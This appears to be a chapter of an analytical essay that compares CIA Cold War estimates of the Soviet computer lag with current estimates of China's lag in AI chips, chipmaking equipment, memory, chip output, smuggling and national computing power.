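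In March 2001 the CIA and Princeton University held a conference on the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* collects the essays that outside scholars wrote for the conference on Soviet politics, the economy, military affairs, and science and technology. In the introduction, a former assistant to President Reagan judged that the intelligence agencies had worked much better than many people assumed. That judgement covered their work as a whole, so it does not show that any particular estimate of the computer lag was accurate.

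The documents needed for a proper review of the computer estimates exist. The CIA's list of papers for the conference includes its May 1986 study of Soviet supercomputing, and Wolcott's dissertation had been available since 1993. A reviewer could compare the study's judgements with the dates and output of the Elbrus-2, the Elektronika SSBIS and the MKP. To review the estimates for minicomputers and memory chips, the reviewer would first need factory records showing when customers received the SM-1700 and how many working 256-kilobit chips each plant produced.

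## Current estimates, in years, of China's lag in AI chips

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will probably stay about four years behind the American company Nvidia until 2030. Their article summarises a longer report by the research group Epoch AI, which put the lag in chip performance at three to four years. Both figures are for finished chips, which depend on several industries that have their own lags.

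Chip design means arranging the circuits before manufacture. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and its name indicates roughly how densely a factory can pack transistors. The node that matters for the lag is the best one a country's factories use in volume. Those factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data.

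### The Ascend 950 and its Nvidia counterparts

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Huawei scheduled the 950DT, which has faster memory, for the fourth quarter. Huawei rates the processor at one petaflop (a million billion calculations a second) on 8-bit numbers and two petaflops on 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to calculate with, and many AI programs can tolerate the lower precision.

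| Chip | First deliveries | 8-bit speed, petaflops | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Power, watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 4.5 | 8 | up to 1,400 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 1.6 | 600 |
| Ascend 950DT | planned for late 2026 | 1 | 4 | – |

The Ascend's power figure comes from TrendForce and is for a card that is built on the 950PR but has slightly slower memory than the standard version. The A100's speed is for whole-number arithmetic, because the chip cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

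The B300 reaches 13.5 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, 6.75 times the Ascend's speed. It also uses more than twice as much power, so it is only about three times as fast per watt.

Epoch AI estimated a four-year lag by comparing the 950DT with the H100, which first shipped in 2022. But the H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the two chips are not functional equivalents. The Ascend falls between the A100 and the H100, and the lag depends on which of them an analyst picks. The 950PR came out about three and a half years after the H100, Nvidia's first chip to offer at least one petaflop, and almost six years after the A100, the newest Nvidia chip it can match. Analysts faced the same choice when they looked for an IBM counterpart to the Soviet Ural computers.

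The table below applies both rules to other measures. The shorter lag runs from the first Nvidia product at least as good as Huawei's, and the longer lag from the newest Nvidia product that Huawei's can match.

| Measure | Huawei product | Nvidia counterparts | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed per chip | 950PR, early 2026 | H100, 2022; A100, 2020 | 3.5–6 |
| 8-bit speed per watt | 950PR card, 2026 | H100, 2022; A100, 2020 | 3.5–6 |
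| Memory bandwidth | 950DT, late 2026 | H200, 2024; H100, 2022 | 2.5–4 |
| 4-bit speed of a whole linked system | Atlas 950 SuperPoD, late 2026 | 576-chip Rubin Ultra system, 2028 | Huawei 1–2 ahead |

For performance per watt, the longer estimate of the lag is more accurate. At its full rating, the Ascend card would do about 1.7 trillion calculations a second per watt, compared with 1.6 trillion for the A100 and 2.8 trillion for the H100. The card may not reach that rating. Huawei sells the 950 in many variants, and *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) attributes this to the small share of processors and memory stacks that meet the target specification.

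The result is reversed for whole systems because Huawei links far more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD is due to connect 8,192 chips, for a nominal 16,384 petaflops on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's current system connects 72 chips and reaches 972 petaflops with B300s. Nvidia's planned 576-chip system will reach about 21,900 petaflops in 2028 if each chip delivers 38 petaflops, Epoch AI's median estimate. TrendForce reports that Huawei claimed its SuperPoD could outperform this system, which was then due in 2027.

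This apparent Chinese lead depends on what counts as one system. Seventeen of Nvidia's 72-chip systems would have slightly more total speed than the SuperPoD, and Nvidia's customers can already connect them, though each chip's link to other systems is nine times slower than its link within its own system. According to Epoch AI, any chip in Nvidia's system can communicate with any other at full speed, while distant chips in the SuperPoD have to share links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much this matters. At 600 watts each, the SuperPoD's chips alone would draw almost five megawatts.

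### Forecasts and tests of performance

The performance ratio between American and Chinese chips can grow while the lag in years stays the same, as it could in the Soviet case. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's late 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projected that they would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expected a similar ratio, about 17.5, in 2027. If the lag stays at four years, a ratio of 6.75 implies that Nvidia's performance doubles every 17 months, and a ratio of 17.5 implies that it doubles every 12.

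These two forecasts are not independent, because both rely on the companies' published plans, and Huawei has since changed its plans. It now intends to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). Cooter reports that the next chip will arrive nine months early (*Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, 2026). If the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei originally planned for that generation, the ratio in early 2027 will be closer to 9 than to 17.

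Announcements were poor evidence of Soviet deliveries, but Huawei's record is better. Huawei announced in September 2025 that the 950PR chip would arrive in early 2026, and it did, though the 960DT is still only planned.

Analysts can also test Chinese chips, which the CIA could seldom do with Soviet computers. McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who found that Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, performed 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, although the two chips' specifications were closer than that. Software accounts for part of the difference. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for one of its models on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

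Specialists disagree about how much this weakness still matters. In September 2026 Epoch AI described Huawei's software as years behind Nvidia's. A month later Shan and Patel called the Ascend software ecosystem mature, after DeepSeek had released several of its programming tools for the chips. Both could be right, because DeepSeek has engineers who can adapt programs to unfamiliar hardware, and most customers don't. Priority users in the Soviet Union had a similar advantage over ordinary users.

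### Chip design

A fair measure of design would compare what Chinese and American engineers could achieve with the same factory. Huawei's phone processors allow a rough version of this comparison, because the work a processor does in each clock cycle depends much more on design than on manufacturing. In June 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compared the Kirin 9030, which Huawei released in late 2025, with other processors on this measure. The Kirin's fastest core was about level with a 2021 design from the British company Arm, a lag of four years. Its medium and small cores were close to Arm designs from 2023, a lag of two years.

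The lag in the design of AI chips is harder to isolate. The B300 has about twice as much processor silicon as the Ascend 950, but even for the same area it is more than three times as fast. That advantage comes from better design as well as denser transistors, higher clock speeds and a larger power supply. Huawei also made the 950's two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, smaller than the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to get more working dies from each wafer, which would mean the change reflects weaker manufacturing rather than weaker design.

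### Process node

SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes the Kirin 9030 on a process called N+3. Ahmad and Wagner measured its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of N6, which Taiwan's TSMC brought into volume production in 2020. By that comparison, SMIC was about five years behind TSMC at the end of 2025.

SMIC has not yet matched TSMC's denser N5 process, which also entered volume production in 2020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that N+3 remains significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. The lag behind N5 is therefore already more than six years and still growing. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could match N5's density. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 in the Ascend 970 of late 2028, which would make the lag about eight years. An estimate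 based only on N6, which SMIC has matched, would leave out this longer lag, just as the CIA's figure for minicomputers left out the 32-bit models.

Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030. If TSMC takes longer to double its density, the lag in years will grow even though the ratio stays the same.

Some measurements would put SMIC ahead of Intel. The narrowest wiring in Huawei's Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes, repeats every 32.5 nanometres, compared with 36 in Intel's latest laptop chips. Ahmad and Wagner call this comparison cherry-picked, because a chip's performance depends on all its layers. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20 per cent faster than Huawei's best core at whole-number calculations and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5.

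Huawei also measures density in its own way, counting the transistors in every layer of a chip but the area of only one layer. On this measure, it plans to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Using the same method for both companies, Ahmad and Wagner put Huawei's 2031 target at 295 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 460 million for a stacked AI chip that the American company AMD planned for 2026.

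### Lithography and other equipment

SMIC uses imported lithography machines, so its process does not show how good China's own machines are. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of very short wavelength and can print the finest patterns in one exposure. Export controls bar ASML from selling them to China. SMIC instead uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and builds up its finest patterns in several steps, which raises costs and the chance of error.

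Each patterning step has to line up with the last. Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that the ASML machine approved for China aligns patterns to within 1.6 nanometres, while the company's newest deep-ultraviolet model, which it is not allowed to sell there, aligns them to within less than one nanometre. Chinese machines are well behind on this measure, but heise gives no figure in years.

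Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and manufacturers were selling chips made with its machines by 2019. China is 24 years behind measured by prototypes, and nine to 11 years behind measured by the 2028 and 2030 dates for working chips. The shorter figures are less certain because they depend on dates that China may not meet. A few working chips would also fall well short of the commercial production that ASML's customers had reached by 2019. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

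China can still import most of the important tools for stacking chips. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. As with Soviet purchases of equipment, these sales do not show how many working chips the factories produce with the machines.

### High-bandwidth memory

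Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the world's best. The Korean company SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022, and HBM3E and HBM4 have followed. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, was expanding production of HBM3-class memory in 2026, so two generations correspond to about four years. Huawei's plans for the Ascend 970 imply memory between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028, which would be a lag of about three to five years, depending on which of the two it resembled more.

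The 950PR may not have HBM at all. Shan and Patel list their test unit as having 128 gigabytes of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the chip probably uses something closer to ordinary phone memory, because the bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor. If Epoch AI is right, an analyst who relied on the label would date the first Ascend chip with Chinese HBM several months too early.

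### What teardowns have found

Specialist firms now buy Chinese chips, take them apart and publish some of what they find. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reports that the Canadian firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor in an Ascend 910B. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the firm later found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, along with older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

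On paper, the 910C came close to the H100 about two and a half years after it, but the 910C shows what Huawei could design and acquire rather than what Chinese factories could make. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. He also notes that the 950 would be less powerful than the 910C by the measure used in American export rules, and suggests that few or none of the earlier chips came from SMIC. Assuming that both the 910C and the 950 were made in China would therefore imply that Chinese manufacturing had got worse.

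Unless a processor's package carries a date, a teardown cannot show when foreign supply ended, because a processor from an old stockpile looks the same as one smuggled recently. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said that the 910C contained the same die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales had stopped since then.

Teardowns can also correct a company's description of its product. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip that uses LogicFolding. The lower of its two layers is mostly memory and input-output circuits, so Huawei has so far stacked much less logic than the name suggests.

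Modern microscopes let analysts see more of a chip than their Cold War predecessors could. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the manufacturing steps as well as the finished circuit. But yield, the share of dies that work, remains largely hidden. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 per cent of phone chips the size of the Kirin 9020 (137 square millimetres) work, but only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work with the same density of defects. By the same calculation, about 35 per cent of dies the size of the Ascend 950's would work. A good phone chip therefore does not show that SMIC can make large AI chips economically.

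The firms have commercial interests too. TechInsights sells its full measurements to subscribers, and Ahmad and Wagner used their report to advertise their company's new laboratory and criticise TechInsights. But competing laboratories can buy the same phone and expose each other's mistakes, whereas few people could check the CIA's secret work on Soviet chips. AI chips are harder to buy than phones, so there is less evidence about them.

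### What executives and officials have said

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2025 that the company's chips were still a generation behind, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia has recently released a new generation about every two years. Ren's description fitted the specifications of Huawei's 910C fairly well, but that chip depended on foreign dies. In September, according to IEEE ComSoc, another Huawei executive, Eric Xu, acknowledged that a single Ascend chip could not match one of Nvidia's, but said that Huawei's SuperPoDs would remain the world's most powerful for years. Huawei sells those systems, so it benefits if customers compare systems instead of chips.

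Nvidia benefits if officials believe the gap is small, because it can then argue that export controls cost it sales without holding China back. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling his Chinese competitors "giants". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that China was one and a half to two years behind in chip design. That is close to the lag for the better Kirin cores, but design is the part of the industry where China is least behind. According to McGuire, concern about competition from Huawei contributed to the administration's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, stresses the growing ratio of American to Chinese chip performance.

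ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in December 2024 that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind, but he did not specify a milestone. His company loses sales to the controls but also gains if investors believe its machines are very hard to copy. His figure is compatible with Sacks's because Fouquet was talking about the most difficult manufacturing equipment and Sacks was talking about design.

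Huang also said that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Its loss of that market is weak evidence that the technical gap has narrowed, because the US government restricted the sales and the Chinese government then encouraged companies to buy domestic chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese AI developers still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

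## Current estimates of China's chip output and computing power

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated this for Epoch AI in November, starting from satellite photographs of the cooling equipment rather than an inventory of Huawei's chips.

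These estimates use the H100-equivalent as their unit, much as estimates of Soviet computers used the Cray-1 equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The unit ignores memory, networking and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Huawei's chips.

### From cooling towers to computing power

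Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can hold. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units at each building and used their type and size to estimate how much heat they could remove. They left out one of the campus's three zones because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI servers. The four finished buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

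The photographs also suggested that three of the four buildings were in use. One image showed water vapour over a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured ghost images, which appear when something moves while the satellite is recording the different colours. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a timeline of the construction, puts those three buildings at 170 megawatts, after allowing for a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the area were occupied.

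Photographs don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building received the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. On that assumption, the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with roughly 1,500 watts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. Each 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents, so the 910Cs provide almost all of the site's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents.

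The 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has 1.13 million, about 14 times the central figure. *Largest AI Data Center*, a note on Epoch AI's methods, explains that Colossus 2's owner disclosed the types and numbers of its chips. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about Horinger, which could have anything from 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. The weakest input is the contents of the racks. If the three buildings were full, the central estimate would rise to about 107,000.

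Cottier and Bye checked their result against Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. The site would hold about 11 per cent of them, which is plausible for one of the largest data centres in China. But the check is not independent, because the same sales estimates helped them decide which chips to assume were in the buildings.

### Why one site cannot stand for a country

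The ratio between two sites' capacities depends on how companies spread their chips among sites as well as how many they have. If Huawei had put all 907,000 of its 910Cs at Horinger, the site would have had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 61 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, but China's total computing power would have been the same. Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese data centres, in Ulanqab and Wuhu, are probably as large as Horinger or slightly larger.

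The comparison is more useful for estimating how many years the largest single sites lag. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it stood at 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size two years later, in August 2026. The formula used earlier for Soviet computers gives almost the same lag, since a 14-fold difference is 3.8 doublings, or 2.2 years at seven months each. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The record had passed that level by February 2025, so Horinger would be about three years behind in early 2028.

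### Wafers, yield and memory

To estimate a country's output of AI chips, an analyst can start at the factory. If SMIC processes W wafers a year for Huawei, each wafer holds N dies, a share Y of the dies work and a share P of the assembled chips survive packaging, then the annual output in H100-equivalents is

C = W × N × Y × P × h / 2

where h is the performance of one chip, and the division by two reflects the two processor dies in each Ascend 950. A common approximation for the number of dies of area A on a round wafer of diameter d is

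N = πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

The second term allows for dies lost at the wafer's edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size of the 950 die.

The table assumes that Huawei's 950 gets 10,000 advanced wafers a month, which is a guess. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 a month in 2026, for phones and other products as well as AI chips. The table also uses Epoch AI's assumption that 80 per cent of chips survive packaging, and counts each 950 as half an H100.

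| Yield of dies | Working dies a year, millions | Finished chips, millions | H100-equivalents, millions | Wafers a month needed for 1.07 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 7,800 |
| 35 per cent | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 4,500 |
| 50 per cent | 8.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 3,100 |
| 70 per cent | 12.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2,200 |

The 35 per cent row uses the yield implied by Epoch AI's example of a phone chip with a 70 per cent yield. The lowest row is also plausible, since a 2024 TrendForce headline in gwern.net's *‘AI hardware’ directory* gives a yield of 20 per cent for Huawei's AI chip of the time.

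The result varies by a factor of 3.5 depending on yield, but memory will probably limit how many chips Huawei can finish in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has enough memory this year for only about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, fewer than the factory would make at any yield in the table. A higher yield would mainly free wafers for other products.

For this reason Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from memory supplies instead of wafers:

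| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Memory other than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Counting only the Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, the share is about 0.5 per cent.

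The estimate of smuggled memory is the weakest input. Epoch AI treated unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips as the proceeds of smuggling, converted it into memory at $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Its production and sales figures are also not fully consistent. It estimates that about 610,000 910Cs were produced by the end of 2025, so sales of 907,000 by March would mean that Huawei sold about 300,000 in one quarter, most of the 430,000 expected for the whole year.

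Huawei's revenue provides another check on the estimate of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that the company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. That works out to $8,000 per chip, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI thinks reasonable for a 950DT. The 950PR may be much cheaper, and chips that Huawei installs in its own data centres may bring in no sales revenue. If these factors don't explain the difference, the estimate is too high.

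*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng 2026) reports that Cambricon, a smaller designer than Huawei, is also expected to gain a much larger share of the domestic market. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese AI chip output, measured by computing power. That share would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

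### Imports and smuggling

China also gets chips from abroad. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. She used two methods, tracking chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and studying the Chinese resale market.

The first method starts with 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists allege have gone missing. An analyst has to lower this figure to exclude chips that never reached China and raise it to include undetected smuggling. If half the alleged chips arrived and investigators found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be 282,000 × 0.5 / 0.25, or 564,000, close to Juniewicz's median of 530,000 for this method. The total would be 1.4 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and 176,000 at 80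 per cent. The detection rate is the estimate's weakest input, because she considers that whole range possible and bases her central rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

For the second method, she multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. She assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and then allowed for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 chips. The two methods agree fairly well, but their ranges are so wide that they were unlikely to disagree seriously.

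Trade statistics provide some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the largest American smuggling case, $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so this one route could account for over a quarter of the median estimate.

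China has legally imported far fewer chips than the rules would allow. In December 2025 the United States agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200, which counts as one H100-equivalent. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) calculates that the new rule could permit sales of up to a million H200s, which would provide more computing power than Huawei is likely to produce all year. None had arrived by April, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls at the Commerce Department, confirmed some purchases but spoke of "very few shipments" (*Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers*, Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2026).

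### Official estimates and their revisions

A year earlier, in June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* describes the number as an upper limit. Kessler also warned that China was catching up quickly.

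Three months later Patel and colleagues put the year's output at 805,000 and called the figure of 200,000 far too low. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at 800,000. Kessler may have meant only chips with Chinese-made processors, since many Ascends contained dies from TSMC. But Patel and colleagues thought SMIC was making enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs, more than Huawei had the memory to finish. If they were right, Kessler's figure would be too low even if he meant only those chips.

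By December 2025 officials had shifted to much higher estimates. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that the decision to allow H200 sales took account of estimates that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI now expects 430,000 910Cs and 1.5 million Ascends of all types. The officials' figure was probably several times too high as a forecast of finished chips. It could still be about right for processor dies, because SMIC could make enough for more than 2 million chips under the assumptions in the wafer table.

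Each estimate suited the policy of the time, since a low one suggested that export controls were working and a high one suggested that refusing to sell the H200 would achieve little. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his written testimony to Congress in July, Kessler (2026) gave no new estimate of Huawei's output.

| Quantity | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips made in 2025 | At most 200,000 (June 2025) | 800,000 (September 2026) | Up |
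| Ascend chips made in 2026 | Under 1 million (September 2025) | 1.5 million (September 2026) | Up |
| 910Cs made in 2026 | "A few million" (December 2025) | 430,000 (September 2026) | Down |
| H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 660,000 (April 2026) | Up |

The forecast of under a million for 2026 came from Patel and colleagues, who expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM. They thought Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 is close to that. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would provide, because Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's estimates of wafer production at CXMT, the main Chinese supplier. Patel and colleagues did not expect Huawei to make hundreds of thousands of chips without HBM, because they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models.

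Some other independent forecasts were too high and others too low. McGuire's most aggressive case for 2026 was 2 million chips, with 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the top of that range is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

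A ChinaTalk analyst made the earlier smuggling estimate. Juniewicz estimated only 23 per cent more chips but 47 per cent more total computing power, because she thought more of the chips were recent models. The ChinaTalk estimate built on a study that put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, according to the Center for New American Security's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Juniewicz also drew on that study, so the three estimates share some assumptions.

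Independent estimates of chip output and smuggling have mostly risen. Nobody outside Huawei has counted its chips, though, so these revisions show only that analysts changed their minds, usually after seeing more evidence. Analysts seem to have been better at working out what a known shortage would prevent than at predicting how Huawei and the smugglers would get around it.

### China's share of the world's computing power

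The smuggling study equates 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents with about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. China had acquired about 1.2 million more legally or from its own factories. Adding the smuggled chips gives China 1.9 million, or roughly 9 per cent of the world total. The share would be 7 per cent with the low estimate of smuggling and 13 per cent with the high one.

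*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives China a higher share, about 15 per cent, against about 70 per cent for the United States. Epoch AI's earlier figures for the two countries came from a database of large AI systems, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), rather than from estimates of all chips sold. The difference between 15 and 9 per cent therefore does not show that China's share fell.

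Tao also cites a total, released at a Chinese industry conference, of 788 exaflops of 16-bit computing in June 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). This is equal to about 800,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC projected 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year, or about 1.05 million H100s. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.2 million without smuggled chips, but the totals may not cover the same machines.

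China compares much more favourably when capacity is measured by electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate that Chinese data centres have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity and American ones 56, a ratio of 43 per cent. These totals include data centres that do no AI work, and an Ascend chip does less computing per watt than a recent Nvidia chip. Earlier published estimates of Chinese capacity differed by a factor of 15.

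All these figures describe where the machines are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that customers in other countries can use many of them, and Feith describes Chinese companies renting American chips in South-East Asia and Virginia. Chinese developers can therefore use more computing power than China contains, but none of these estimates shows how much more.

### From a share to a lag

According to the House committee's letter, the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If that is right and China has 9 per cent, China has 12 per cent as much as the United States, which puts it 3.1 doublings behind. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about as much computing power in 2026 as the whole world had at the end of 2025, so world capacity is doubling in a year or less. At one doubling a year, China's lag is about three years. If American capacity doubles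 every seven months, as the record for the largest site does, the lag is less than two years. With the two-year doubling time assumed earlier for Soviet computers, the same gap would mean a lag of six years.

The lag is longer for chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, so a one-year doubling time is reasonable for output too.

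| Measure | Chinese share of the American figure | Lag with a one-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power installed, end of 2025 | 12 per cent | 3 years |
| Huawei's output in 2026 against Nvidia's | 4 per cent | 4.7 years |
| Huawei's output with Chinese HBM only | 0.5 per cent | 7.6 years |

If Nvidia's output grew faster than this in the early years of the AI boom, the two longer lags are too high, but the order would stay the same. China has more computing power than its factories could have supplied because it bought, stockpiled and smuggled foreign chips, including many of the dies in the 910Cs at Horinger. Its manufacturing lag is longer still by some measures, at more than six years for TSMC's N5 process and 24 years for a prototype EUV machine.

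Even the shortest of these lags, three years, leaves the United States with eight times as much computing power as China.

### Work that many weaker chips can do

A national total of this kind, like the Soviet one that the CIA studied in 1986, counts a thousand scattered chips the same as a thousand in one building. This is reasonable for answering users' questions, because one user's request does not depend on another's, and a company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Producing each word of an answer requires reading the model's parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth can matter more than calculating speed. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM is 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, almost three times its share by calculating speed.

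Training one large model requires much more coordination. The chips work on different parts of a batch of data, then combine their results before any of them can start the next step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Nvidia tested this method with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. At two bytes per parameter, a site would send 680 gigabytes at every step, which would take more than five seconds on a one-terabit-per-second link. Developers can reduce the delay by sending less data or synchronising less often, so distance is less of an obstacle than it was for Soviet institutes without fast connections.

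Within one site, Huawei can make up for slower chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, each about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell. Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips, so Huawei's, with 5.3 times as many, has almost twice the total speed. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the Chinese company Meituan reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If these were as fast as 910Cs, they would equal about 38,000 H100s, less than half of Horinger's total.

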